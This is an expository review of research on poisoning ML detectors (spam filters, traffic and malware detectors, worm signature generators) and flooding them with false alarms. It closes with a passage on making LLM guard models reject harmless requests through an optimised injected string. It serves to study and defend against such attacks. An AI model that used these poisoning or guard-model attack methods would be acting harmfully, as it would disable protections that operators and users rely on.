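In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) poisoned a detector for Abilene, a backbone network connecting 12 sites. The detector receives the traffic volume on each link every five minutes. Ordinary volumes tend to rise and fall together, so a few patterns account for most of the variation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds those patterns, four in this case, and the detector raises an alarm when they leave too much of the current traffic unexplained.

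The attacker controls one of the sites and plans a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic. In the week before, they send junk traffic along the route the flood will take and vary its volume sharply. PCA fits its patterns to whatever varies most, so the patterns come to include variation along that route. When the flood comes, more of it looks like normal variation.

On clean data, the detector missed 4% of these floods. Increasing traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% doubled that rate, and an increase of 10% raised it to 24%. So an attacker who poisoned the detector for only one week would still be caught about three times in four. Giving PCA more patterns did not help the defence.

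The attackers did better when they spread the poisoning over several weeks, which Rubinstein and colleagues call a "boiling frog" strategy, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. When traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks, the flood had a 50% chance of going undetected. The total increase was at most about 16%, so the comparison with the one-week attack is not exact. But each retraining made the next increase look less unusual, and 5% growth in a week is easy to mistake for drift. The same group later developed a defence for this kind of detector in *Antidote* (2009).

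In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov work out how far a patient attacker can get against the simpler centroid detector. This detector accepts an event as normal if it lies inside a sphere of radius r around c, the average of n past events. The attacker wants to send an event A that lies outside the sphere. They can add events but cannot alter or delete other people's.

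At each step, the attacker's best move is to send an event just inside the sphere, on the side nearest to A. The detector accepts it, and the average at the sphere's centre moves slightly towards A. The attacker repeats this from the new edge until A falls inside the sphere. How far the centre can move, measured in radii, depends on which past events the detector keeps and how much of the traffic the attacker controls.

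| Situation | How far the centre can move, in radii |
|---|---|
| The detector keeps all past events, and the attacker sends i new ones | at most ln(1 + i/n) |
| The detector keeps a fixed number n of events, and the attacker sends all i new ones | i/n |
| The same fixed memory, but the attacker sends only a share ν of the traffic | on average at most ν/(1 − ν), however long the attack lasts |

In the first row, the number of events the attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the centre moves. Moving it by three radii takes about 19n events, compared with 3n in the second row. However, a detector that keeps all past events adapts more and more slowly to harmless drift.

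The third row follows from a balance of two forces. When the centre has moved D radii, the attacker's events push it further at a rate proportional to ν. Innocent events average out at the original centre, so they tend to pull the displaced centre back, at a rate proportional to (1 − ν)D. The centre stops where the two rates are equal, at D = ν/(1 − ν). An attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can therefore move the centre by at most about 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts.

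How reassuring that is depends on how far outside the sphere real attacks lie. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of web-server exploit against a detector trained on genuine web requests. All lay within 0.18 radii of the boundary, so an attacker would not need to move the sphere far to include any of them. By the formula, the attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. In a simulation of the exploit that needed 15.2%, the attack failed with a 14% share and succeeded with 16%, so the formula was fairly accurate.

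At such short distances, a long memory does little to protect a detector that learned from 1,000 events. An attacker who sends all the new events would need about 180 to bring the furthest of these exploits inside the boundary if the detector has a fixed memory, and about 196 if it never forgets. The main protection is other people's traffic. Kloft and Laskov expect the cost of competing with the traffic on a busy public site to deter attackers who are after money. An attacker can much more easily dominate the traffic to a server that gets a few hundred requests a day.

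The bound also assumes that the detector learns from every innocent event. In practice, as the centre moves, some innocent events on the far side end up outside the sphere. They raise false alarms, and if the detector learns only from events it accepts, they also stop pulling the centre back. The attacker could then move faster. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule: if the false-positive rate exceeds a limit α, the owners restore an earlier version of the detector and suspend its learning. The bound becomes

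(ν + α(1 − ν)) ÷ ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With a 5% share and a limit of 0.5%, this is about 0.058 radii, only slightly more than the 0.053 in the simpler case. Such a hiding attack can therefore cause false alarms as a side effect, and owners who watch for them restrict how far it can go. An exploit close enough to the boundary can still get through without the attack reaching the limit.

### Quiet results from conspicuous means

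The accuracy condition applies to the detector after training and does not limit how much data the attacker plants or how strange that data looks. Several of these attacks would be much easier to notice during preparation than after they had succeeded.

In an extreme case, Graham-Cumming tried to dilute a spam filter with one-word messages. Each planted message had the header of a real spam message, which made the filter classify it as spam. The filter weighted words by the share of spam messages that contained them, so each added message reduced the weight of the usual spam words.

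Graham-Cumming tested between 10 and 100 planted messages for every real spam message. At 100 planted messages per real one, the filter's detection rate fell from 99.80% to just under 97%. At 40 or more, the filter also stopped blocking a good message that it had previously blocked. Users would have seen a few more spam messages and had slightly fewer good messages blocked.

The mail server's owners would have seen the total number of messages rise from 10,075 to more than 350,000, about 35 times as many. The attacker had to plant nearly 3,400 messages for each additional spam message that got through. The owners could have defeated the attack by deleting rare words from the filter's database or by not letting the filter train on all its own verdicts. The attack also weakened the filter against all spam, so a spammer who paid for it would have helped every competitor. Graham-Cumming points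 out, however, that some filters count words instead of messages, and that an attacker could dilute those counts with fewer messages by putting many random words in each.

Commercial malware detectors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs, according to Severi and colleagues, so poisoning even one per cent of the training data would take between a hundred thousand and several million files. Shapira and colleagues estimate that a fully successful version of their attack would take a few million, which an attacker might upload through a large network of hijacked computers. They expect the additions to go unnoticed because VirusTotal receives millions of files a day. The total volume may not stand out, but millions of harmless files with the same three superfluous sections could still attract attention.

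They also suggest a less direct route, in which the attacker contributes code to a widely used software library, perhaps as a fix for a security flaw, and hides the trigger in it. Other developers then build the library into their products, and third parties upload some of those products to the public collections. The poisoned files would come from many unrelated, honest sources. The attacker cannot choose which files carry the trigger, and poisoning works less well with randomly chosen files, but Shapira and colleagues found that it still works. They did not carry out the library attack.

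Attackers have tried to poison detectors in use. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) calls Gmail's spam filter "our classifier" and reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead it by marking huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping that the filter will learn from the reports. These spammers supply the labels themselves, unlike someone who uploads files to VirusTotal. Bursztein counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

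The aim fits a hiding attack, since a successful spammer would get mail through a filter that people still trusted. But the method was easy to notice, because it took masses of reports from accounts that the spammers controlled or had created, and Google could count them. Bursztein recommends, among other precautions, limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data, which would force attackers to spread their reports over more accounts.

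Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the four attempts changed what the filter let through, or how Google noticed them. Gmail also combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so misleading one model would not necessarily get a message delivered. His count is good evidence that spammers consider poisoning worth trying on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence of how often poisoning happens, because it includes only the attempts Google detected, and a campaign with few, scattered reports would have been the least likely to be detected.

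## Making a detector unusable by poisoning its training data

An attacker who wants the owners to give up on a detector can ignore the condition that limited the attacks in the last section. The poisoned detector's accuracy on ordinary data, A_P, no longer has to stay close to A₀, and the attacker gains more the further it falls. Attackers usually do this by causing false alarms, so the aim becomes to

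maximise Pr(s_P(x) > τ) for harmless events x

The quickest way for an attacker to make a detector unusable is to cause false alarms, because harmless events are so much more common than intrusions. In the hypothetical network described earlier, missing every intrusion would add 90 errors a day, while flagging 1% of the harmless events would add about 10,000 false alarms.

The labels needed to cause false alarms can also be easier to get than those needed to plant a blind spot. An attacker who wants false alarms needs examples that resemble ordinary events but are labeled "harmful", and a spammer gets that label by sending spam. To plant a blind spot in a malware detector, the attacker needed files that antivirus engines would label harmless.

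### A dictionary sent as spam

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried this on SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. In their scenario, an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail it receives. The attacker sends messages containing huge numbers of ordinary words, and the filter trains on them as spam. As in clean-label poisoning, the label is correct, since the messages really are spam.

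SpamBayes gives each word w a score based on how often it has appeared in each kind of mail:

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) ÷ [N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w)]

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain w. A score near 0 suggests legitimate mail and a score near 1 suggests spam.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and a word appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09. If the attacker then sends 101 messages containing the word, N_S rises to 5,101 and N_S(w) to 106. This raises the score to 0.68, so the word now counts against a message instead of in its favour. The table adds two more hypothetical words.

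| Spam messages with the word | Legitimate messages with the word | Score before | Score after 101 attack messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 3,000 | 4,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The attack hardly changes the scores of words that appear in most mail, but these words have little effect on the filter's decisions. SpamBayes classifies a message using at most 150 words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. Less common words therefore determine most classifications, and the attack changes their scores the most. SpamBayes moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value, but this does little to counter the attack because every word in the attacker's list now appears at least 101 times in the training data.

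The filter combines the word scores into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels a message spam if the score is above 0.9, legitimate if it is 0.15 or lower, and "unsure" in between. Raising the score of a word never lowers the score of a message that contains it, and adding a word to the attack doesn't change the scores of other words. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include every possible word, which a dictionary approximates.

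Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on emails from the energy company Enron. They compared attacks using an English dictionary of 98,568 words with attacks using the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, it made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would then gain nothing from keeping the filter, though they didn't test this on users.

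The attack is more conspicuous than the 1% figure suggests. When attack messages made up 2% of the total, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set, and the dictionary version 7 times as many. Each attack message was more than 300 times as long as an average one. Nelson and colleagues argue that the number of messages is more visible than the number of words, and that an attacker could adapt to checks on message size.

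An attacker could adapt by dividing the same text among messages of average length, but would have to send about 32,000 of them, more than three times the number in the original training set. These messages would also increase N_S so much that the example word's score would reach only 0.22. A shorter, better chosen list of words would require fewer messages, but the published result depends on enormous messages.

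The attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so owners might try to repair the filter by changing its thresholds. Nelson and colleagues tested a version of the filter that set its thresholds from the training data. It never labelled legitimate mail as spam. But even with 1% of the training data poisoned, it labelled almost all spam "unsure", so users would still have had to sort the spam themselves.

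### A few ordinary words in every spam message

Four years earlier, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, had used much shorter messages but poisoned all the spam. Their data contained 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages. They drew words at random from a list of the 1,000 most common in English and added two to the subject line and 100 to the body of each spam message, in both the training and the test data.

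Graham-Cumming reported two falls in precision from this study. The larger, to 67%, was for a filter that used all words, which went from blocking about 87 legitimate messages to about 235. The smaller was for a filter that used only the most informative words, which went from blocking about 28 to about 88. Both filters also caught slightly more spam, rising from 99.6% to 100%.

Spammers using this attack would add words that made their own mail less likely to arrive, hoping users would eventually abandon their filters. Stern and colleagues compared this to a prisoner's dilemma. The attack needs all the most active spammers to take part, but any one of them could leave the words out and get more mail delivered than the others. The researchers also expected the attack to take a very long time against filters that had already learned from plenty of clean mail, and did not consider it an immediate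 danger.

Lowd and Meek's good-word attack used some of the same words to get spam past the filter, until retraining removed the advantage. If retraining goes further and makes the filter treat those words as evidence of spam, the filter becomes more likely to block legitimate mail that contains them. Graham-Cumming reports that Postini, which sold a different kind of filter, warned customers about this.

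Stern and colleagues suggested giving less weight to words that a stranger could guess the user would use. The filter would then rely more on words such as the names of friends and colleagues, which are hard to guess and absent from most dictionaries. Graham-Cumming reviewed this and other work in 2006 and concluded that poisoning a spam filter was real but "either impractical or defeatable". The dictionary attack is harder to call impractical, since one sender could carry it out with 101 messages. It was still defeatable, because checking each message's effect on the filter before training on it caught every attack message in a small trial.

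### Blocking a single message

Nelson and colleagues also describe a focused attack, which makes the filter block one particular message. Their example is a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. Once the filter learns to associate these words with spam, it may block the bid.

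The same formula applies, but the attacker knows more about the message and can leave out the rest of the dictionary. The scores of words in the attack rise sharply, while those of other words fall slightly because the total number of spam messages has grown. In the example above, the score of a word the attacker leaves out would fall from 0.091 to 0.089 after 101 attack messages. The attacker can therefore succeed without guessing the whole message.

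To test this, Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate messages as targets and trained the filter on 5,000 others, half of them spam. They sent 300 attack messages and varied the chance that the attacker had guessed each word in the target. When that chance was 30%, the attack changed the classification of 60% of the targets. When it was 50% but only 100 attack messages were sent, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. The paper describes the 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000, so one of these numbers must be wrong. If 16% is correct, the attacker sent about 800 messages.

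Standard terminology classes the focused attack as an availability attack because it causes a false positive. But the contractor needs the filter to stay in use and work normally on other mail, because the rival's bid would arrive if the customer switched it off. The attack therefore has to go unnoticed, even though it causes the same type of error as attacks meant to disable the filter. A customer who has never heard of the bid has no particular reason to look for it in the spam folder, and the check that caught the dictionary messages could not distinguish the focused ones from ordinary spam.

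### Decoys from a worm

Other early poisoning attacks targeted systems that learn to recognise worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers over a network. A polymorphic worm changes most of its bytes with each copy, but a few bytes usually have to stay the same for it to break into a machine. Polygraph, a research system, collected suspicious traffic and learned these fixed bytes from it, so that a firewall could use them as a signature to block the worm.

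Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, designed a worm that sends a decoy with every copy of itself. The decoy looks suspicious enough for Polygraph to collect it but lacks the worm's fixed bytes. Polygraph's developers had found that it could still learn when 80% of the suspicious traffic was irrelevant. With one decoy per copy, decoys make up only 50% of the worm's traffic, but the attacker chooses what they contain.

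For two of its three types of signature, Polygraph groups similar pieces of traffic and keeps whatever the members of a group have in common. Each decoy shares some random strings with its own copy of the worm, and these strings are rarer in normal traffic than the fixed bytes. Polygraph therefore tends to group each copy with its decoy and build a signature from the random strings, which the next copy of the worm will not contain.

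The third type adds up scores for all the strings it finds in a piece of traffic. Each string t has the score

λ(t) = log [Pr(t | suspicious) ÷ Pr(t | harmless)]

To exploit this, the decoys contain overlapping pieces of a string that is fairly common in harmless traffic. One example was "Firefox/0.10.1", the name and version of a web browser, which appeared in 12.2% of the web requests that Perdisci and colleagues sampled. This string contains six different nine-character pieces. After training on the decoys, Polygraph treats each piece as a sign of the worm. A harmless request from that browser contains all six, so its total score can be higher than the worm's.

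In one test, the suspicious traffic consisted of ten copies of the worm and ten decoys containing pieces of this string and one other. At the highest threshold that still caught the worm, the signature also flagged 11.74% of harmless requests. At any higher threshold, it missed every copy. The owners would have to choose between blocking more than a tenth of their harmless web traffic and letting the worm through, and either choice would benefit the worm's author.

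Perdisci and colleagues write that 50% noise can prevent Polygraph from producing useful signatures most of the time. With one decoy per copy, their results support this for the third type of signature, which failed in 90% to 100% of trials, but all three types failed together in only 44% of trials in one group and 20% in another. With two decoys per copy, the joint failure rates rose to 62% and 85%. The researchers wrote their own version of Polygraph from its published description because the original software was not available.

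The NIST (2025) taxonomy calls this the first known poisoning attack, although the experiment by Stern and colleagues is two years older. The taxonomy also describes the worm attack and the dictionary attack as "white-box", meaning the attacker knows the algorithm, the training data and the model. That overstates what a dictionary attacker needs to know, which is roughly how the filter learns and which language the victim uses. They don't need to see any of the victim's mail.

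### Computing the most damaging examples

These attackers exploited peculiarities of a particular learning method. A more general approach is to treat the choice of poison as an optimisation problem. With T for the clean training data and P for the planted data, the attacker wants to

maximise L(f_P) over P, where f_P is the detector that minimises the training loss on T and P together

Here L measures the trained detector's errors on ordinary events. The attacker's problem is bilevel because it contains another optimisation problem, training the detector. Changing the poison changes the trained detector, so the attacker has to retrain after each change or estimate the result.

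According to NIST, researchers have used this method against linear regression, neural networks and support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. The attacker may need full access to the model and its training data. Without it, they can compute the poison on a substitute model and hope it works on the real one. Mislabeling examples takes less knowledge, but the attacker may have to mislabel a large share of the training data.

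### Harmless apps with a malware signature

Attackers who can't set training labels may be able to trick the software that sets them. Many developers of Android malware detectors take their labels from VirusTotal, treating an app as malicious if enough of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flag it. These engines often rely on signatures, such as a characteristic string of bytes or the hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) of a known malicious file.

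In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) exploit this with an attack they call label spoofing. The attacker takes a harmless app, adds a small file that antivirus engines recognise as malicious, and uploads the result. The file can be as small as 22 bytes and doesn't make the app do anything harmful. The usual tools for extracting an app's features ignore the file because it is in a folder for resources such as images and screen layouts. The engines flag the app because of the added file, so the detector's training data pairs the features of a harmless app with the label "malicious".

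The researchers uploaded 160 such apps to VirusTotal. Engines flagged all of them, an average of 13 out of 62 engines per app. As a control, they unpacked and rebuilt more than 20,000 harmless apps without adding the malicious file, and no engine flagged any of them. The added file therefore caused the labels.

Lan and colleagues simulated the rest of the attack by relabelling harmless apps in their own collection, to avoid contaminating public data. They had about 41,000 apps, roughly half of them malicious, and used 80% for training. The table gives the share of malware each detector caught when its threshold allowed a false-positive rate of 1%. Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan extract features from an app in different ways, mainly from its permissions and the functions it calls.

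| Detector | No poison | 1% poison | 10% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, support vector machine | 92.4% | 91.4% | 74.6% | 57.3% |
| Drebin, boosted decision trees | 96.5% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Drebin, neural network | 90.3% | 88.3% | 56.6% | 46.7% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 85.8% | 85.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| MalScan, random forest | 88.4% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 81.6% |

Poison percentages are shares of the whole training set, so 1% means 328 apps. At 20%, the attacker has spoofed about two-fifths of the harmless apps, and three of the five detectors still catch more than 80% of malware.

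In the version of the study published in an IEEE journal in 2026, Lan and colleagues still state that 1% poison can reduce performance by 15% at a low false-positive rate. The large experiment offers little support for this. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the neural network's detection rate fell from 54.9% to 43.3%, but the other four detectors each lost less than four percentage points. All five declines were smaller than the standard deviation across ten repetitions. With 10% or 20% poison, the damage to the neural network and the support vector machine is much clearer.

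Label spoofing is far less efficient than the dictionary attack, which made the filter misclassify a third of legitimate mail with 1% of the training messages. This is probably because a single email can hold nearly every word the filter knows, while a spoofed app has only the features of one ordinary app.

The table shows the damage as misses because Lan and colleagues held the false-positive rate fixed. When they instead held the detection rate at 95%, 10% poison raised the neural network's false-positive rate from 2.1% to 11.1% and the boosted trees' rate from 0.6% to 1.4%. As with Polygraph, the poison makes harmless and harmful events harder to separate, and the owners' choice of threshold determines which errors they see. Owners who keep adjusting the threshold to reduce false alarms may not realise that the detector has become worse at finding malware.

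### Making one app look malicious

Lan and colleagues found a much stronger effect when they targeted a single app, TikTok. They added slightly different copies of its features to the training data, all labelled as malware. At a false-positive rate of 1%, five copies, or 0.015% of the training set, were enough to make four of the five detectors flag the real TikTok in every repetition. The fifth, a neural network, flagged it in 80% of repetitions. Detection of malware changed by only about a percentage point.

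The result depended heavily on the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the support vector machine never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 copies. The boosted trees did not flag it with five copies, but flagged it in half the repetitions with 50 and in all of them with 500. The two random forests remained easy to mislead, and with five copies they flagged it in 80% to 90% of repetitions.

Lan and colleagues tried a defence that removes training examples whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours. It did little against 100 spoofed copies at a false-positive rate of 1%, probably because the copies were so similar that they were one another's nearest neighbours. Even when there was no attack, the defence cut the MalScan detector's detection rate from 66.8% to 18.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

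A real attacker would face further obstacles. Changing an app invalidates its developer's digital signature, so antivirus companies could keep a list of trusted signatures and treat altered copies separately. The TikTok copies also existed only as lists of features. Lan and colleagues propose making real copies by adding code that never runs, but they did not build and upload any.

As with the focused attack on mail, the attacker wants people to keep trusting the detector, because a warning about TikTok harms TikTok's reputation only if users believe it. A competitor could have a commercial reason to cause such warnings, or to cause so many that customers lose confidence in the antivirus product.

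### The accusation against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters reported allegations that Kaspersky Lab, a security company based in Moscow, had done something similar to its rivals. In *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, Menn (2015) cited two anonymous former employees who said the company had secretly tried to make competing antivirus products, including those of Microsoft, AVG and Avast, classify harmless files as malicious. Some of the products had allegedly deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers.

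The former employees said that staff had studied competitors' software to learn how to fool it, according to Krebs on Security (2015). iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals* reports their claim that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller companies he believed were copying his products. The attacks allegedly peaked between 2009 and 2013, according to Dark Reading (2015).

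Eugene Kaspersky called the story "complete BS". In a statement two weeks after the first report, Kaspersky Lab (2015) said that it had "never conducted any secret campaign to trick competitors into generating false positives". The company dismissed the accusations as the work of disgruntled former employees and questioned whether emails that Reuters had obtained were genuine.

There is less dispute that antivirus companies could mislead one another. The head of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security that both companies had experimented with ways to expose vendors who accepted rivals' malware reports without checking them. Kaspersky Lab also mentioned an experiment, which it followed with industry-wide discussions. Experiments to expose a weakness are different from a secret campaign to damage competitors, and the public accounts do not establish that the campaign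 took place.

Kaspersky Lab also said it had been a victim. In 2012, an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal, and several companies' products, including Kaspersky's, then raised false alarms. Leading vendors met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the incidents, but in 2015 Kaspersky Lab said it was still unclear who was responsible. These accounts do not show whether the affected products used learned detectors or copied other companies' verdicts. Lan and colleagues believe they were the first to identify attackers who want antivirus software to flag harmless files, but the industry had evidently been discussing such attacks for more than a decade.

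## Flooding a detector with false alarms

An attacker who can't influence a detector's training can still make it unusable by sending harmless events that look harmful. Each one raises an alarm that someone has to investigate.

Flooding a detector with false alarms is easier than evasion in one respect, because a decoy doesn't have to do anything. Malware that evades a detector must still run, and spam must still sell something, but an attacker can make a decoy by copying the features of a known attack and leaving out the part that makes it work. Barreno and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows where a detector's decision boundary lies can also manipulate normal events so that the detector misclassifies them. Attackers need this second method when they want the detector to reject other people's events.

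### When a detector becomes unusable

Let V be the value of catching one harmful event and C the cost of checking one alarm. Acting on alarms pays only if

precision × V > C, or equivalently V ÷ C > 1 ÷ precision

A detector is unusable in this sense when one true detection is worth less than the effort of checking all the alarms it takes to find it. The table applies this rule as an attacker adds false alarms to the hypothetical network detector, which catches 90 intrusions a day.

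| False alarms a day | Precision | Number of checks a catch must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (no attack) | 8.3% | 12 |
| 2,000 | 4.3% | 23 |
| 5,000 | 1.8% | 57 |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 112 |
| 100,000 | 0.09% | 1,112 |

Raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% cuts precision from about 8% to 0.9%. To do this, the attacker has to add about 9,000 false alarms a day, or one every ten seconds.

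Whether that makes the detector unusable depends on what an intrusion costs. If a check takes ten minutes and costs $10, catching an intrusion has to be worth about $1,120 instead of $120 to justify the checks. Many companies would still pay that, but they would need about 210 analysts instead of 23, each working eight-hour days, and most would run out of staff long before the checks stopped being worth the money.

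The calculation assumes that every alarm takes the same effort to check. An analyst might dismiss ten thousand identical alarms from one address after a single look, so a flood has to be varied enough to prevent this.

The rule also changes when a detector blocks events automatically. If a correct block is worth B and a wrong one does harm H, blocking pays only if

precision × B > (1 − precision) × H

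When B and H are equal, precision has to exceed 50%. However, blocking the attacker's own decoys does almost no harm, because nobody wanted them delivered. To make automatic blocking harmful, the attacker has to get other people's events blocked.

### Flooding detectors that follow rules

The first well-known flooding tools targeted detectors that used fixed rules instead of learning from data. In 2001 Coretez Giovanni released Stick, which used the published rules of Snort, an open-source intrusion detector, to generate matching network packets. A similar program, Snot, appeared at about the same time. Neither program had to break into anything, because a packet that matched a rule was enough to raise an alarm.

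Many of these packets did not belong to any real connection. Snort's developers responded by letting it track connections and ignore packets outside one. This made flooding harder, but an attacker can still open a real connection and send the suspicious content through it.

An attacker can flood a learned detector with false alarms by replaying known attacks against machines that aren't vulnerable to them, or by using a copy of the detector to search for events that it scores highly. Such a detector has no rule file from which the attacker could copy the patterns that trigger alarms.

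### How people respond to unreliable alarms

The rule above describes what owners should do if they weigh costs and benefits. People may stop responding much earlier. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson imagined a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion affected ten records, so the base rate was 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector caught every intrusion and flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records, about a third of its alarms would be false.

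Axelsson also considered 100 false alarms a day. With two intrusions, precision would be about 2%, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off". By the rule above, checking all 102 alarms would still be worthwhile if catching an intrusion were worth more than 51 checks. But Axelsson believed that with precision this low, a security officer would stop trusting the alarms and learn to ignore them all, even when there were few enough to investigate.

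An attacker may find it easy to discredit a good detector on a small network. If Axelsson's installation normally had one false alarm a day, 99 decoys would be enough to reach his 2%. The attacker would be trying to make the officer distrust the detector, which takes far fewer alarms than using up the officer's time.

Axelsson's calculation is sound, but he had little evidence about how the security officer would respond to false alarms. He wrote that nobody had run experiments on this in intrusion detection, and he relied instead on studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies seemed to indicate that most operators would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

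In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's alarms, and then interviewed 21. The practitioners confirmed that their tools had high false-positive rates and that people had to check alarms by hand, but they attributed most of the supposed false positives to "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detected what it was looking for but the activity had a legitimate explanation. These teams were still working at levels of precision that Axelsson expected people to reject, although the samples were small and self-reported, so they cannot show how many alarms the teams ignored.

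In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance* (Layman and Roden, 2023), participants judged whether simulated alarms were true or false. False alarms made up 50% of the alarms for one group and 86% for the other. The 86% group had 47% lower median precision and took 40% longer, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they recognised.

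The second group may have judged alarms just as well as the first, despite its lower precision. Suppose an analyst recognises 80% of real attacks and wrongly accepts 20% of false alarms. Their precision would be 80% when half the alarms are false and 39% when 86% are false, so it would fall by about half with no change in judgement. The extra time is better evidence of a burden on the analyst. The experiment also could not show people abandoning a detector, because the participants' task was to judge the alarms.

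Companies that sell tools for sorting alarms often publish surveys on "alarm fatigue", in which security staff say they are overwhelmed or that they ignore alarms. The answers may well be honest, but they are opinions, and the companies profit if customers believe the problem is serious. The surveys cannot establish at what point a flood of false alarms makes people stop looking.

### Phantom objects in camera images

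When a detector's output goes to other software, an attacker can use false alarms to use up computing time rather than to wear out a human operator. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) attacked YOLO object detectors. These detectors first propose thousands of boxes that might contain objects and discard those with low confidence. Non-maximum suppression then compares the remaining boxes and removes those that overlap too much with a higher-scoring one. This step takes longer when more boxes pass the confidence threshold.

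The researchers computed one pattern of small pixel changes that an attacker could add to every frame of a video. They optimised it for three aims:

- raising the confidence of boxes that would normally fall below the threshold
- making the boxes small, so that they overlap less and fewer drop out at each step
- keeping the objects that the detector found in the original image

The pattern they judged to give the best balance increased processing time by 45%, and the detector still found 77% of the original objects. In a separate test on video, the detector's speed fell from about 40 frames a second to about 16. Random noise of the same strength did not slow the detector.

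The aims partly conflict. When the researchers dropped the third aim, preserving the original detections, 19,200 boxes reached the comparison step, but the detector found only 18% of the original objects. They had included that aim so that the attack would go unnoticed for longer. An attacker who wants to disable a detector may therefore also try to hide the cause.

As *Phantom Sponges* describes non-maximum suppression, doubling the number of boxes roughly quadruples the work in the worst case. If each round compares one box with all the remaining boxes and removes only that box, n boxes need n(n − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons. The paper nevertheless gives the worst-case running time as factorial in the number of boxes, which would make the step impractically slow beyond a few dozen. According to *Overload* (2023), the step takes negligible time on high-end graphics processors and is a concern mainly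 on small devices.

Several newer detectors don't use non-maximum suppression. They evaluate a fixed number of possible objects in every frame, so phantom objects cannot slow them down. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) instead attacked the next stage, the tracker, which matches the objects in each frame with those in earlier frames. Each additional object adds possible matches, and a phantom that persists creates work in later frames too.

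The experiments ran three detectors on recordings of real driving, using a small computer of the kind built into vehicles and robots. As in the earlier study, the attacker had full access to the detector and added the same pattern to every frame. The attacker designed the pattern to favor phantom objects that were far apart, because the tracker might merge nearby ones into a single object.

With pixel changes of at most 8 levels out of 255, which Gu and colleagues treat as a realistic limit, the whole process took between 1.09 and 1.47 times as long with a standard tracker, ByteTrack. It still finished every frame within the 33 milliseconds available at 30 frames a second. When they allowed changes of up to 32 levels, one detector with ByteTrack took 6.9 times as long and missed 62% of its deadlines. Two other trackers took more than 13 times as long and missed every deadline.

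*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey by some of the same researchers, emphasises this difference between slowing a model and making a system fail. A system with time to spare can absorb a delay that would make another miss its deadlines. Precision is the wrong measure here because the camera system becomes unusable when its detections arrive too late, even if they include every real object.

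Both camera attacks alter the digital image before it reaches the detector. Someone standing in front of the camera would have to achieve the same effect with a physical object or projected light, and these results don't show that this is possible.

### False alarms in front of language models

Many services that use language models check each request with a guard model, a separate classifier that blocks requests it labels unsafe. Most research on guard models concerns "jailbreaks", which get harmful requests through, but an attacker can also try to get harmless requests blocked.

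*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) studies an attacker who inserts a short string into a user's prompt template, the text that an application adds to each request. The attack starts from an openly harmful instruction, such as one about making a bomb. It then repeatedly replaces and deletes parts, keeping changes that make the string shorter and less obviously harmful as long as the guard model still rejects requests containing it. One resulting string was "buffs bombkup deton it".

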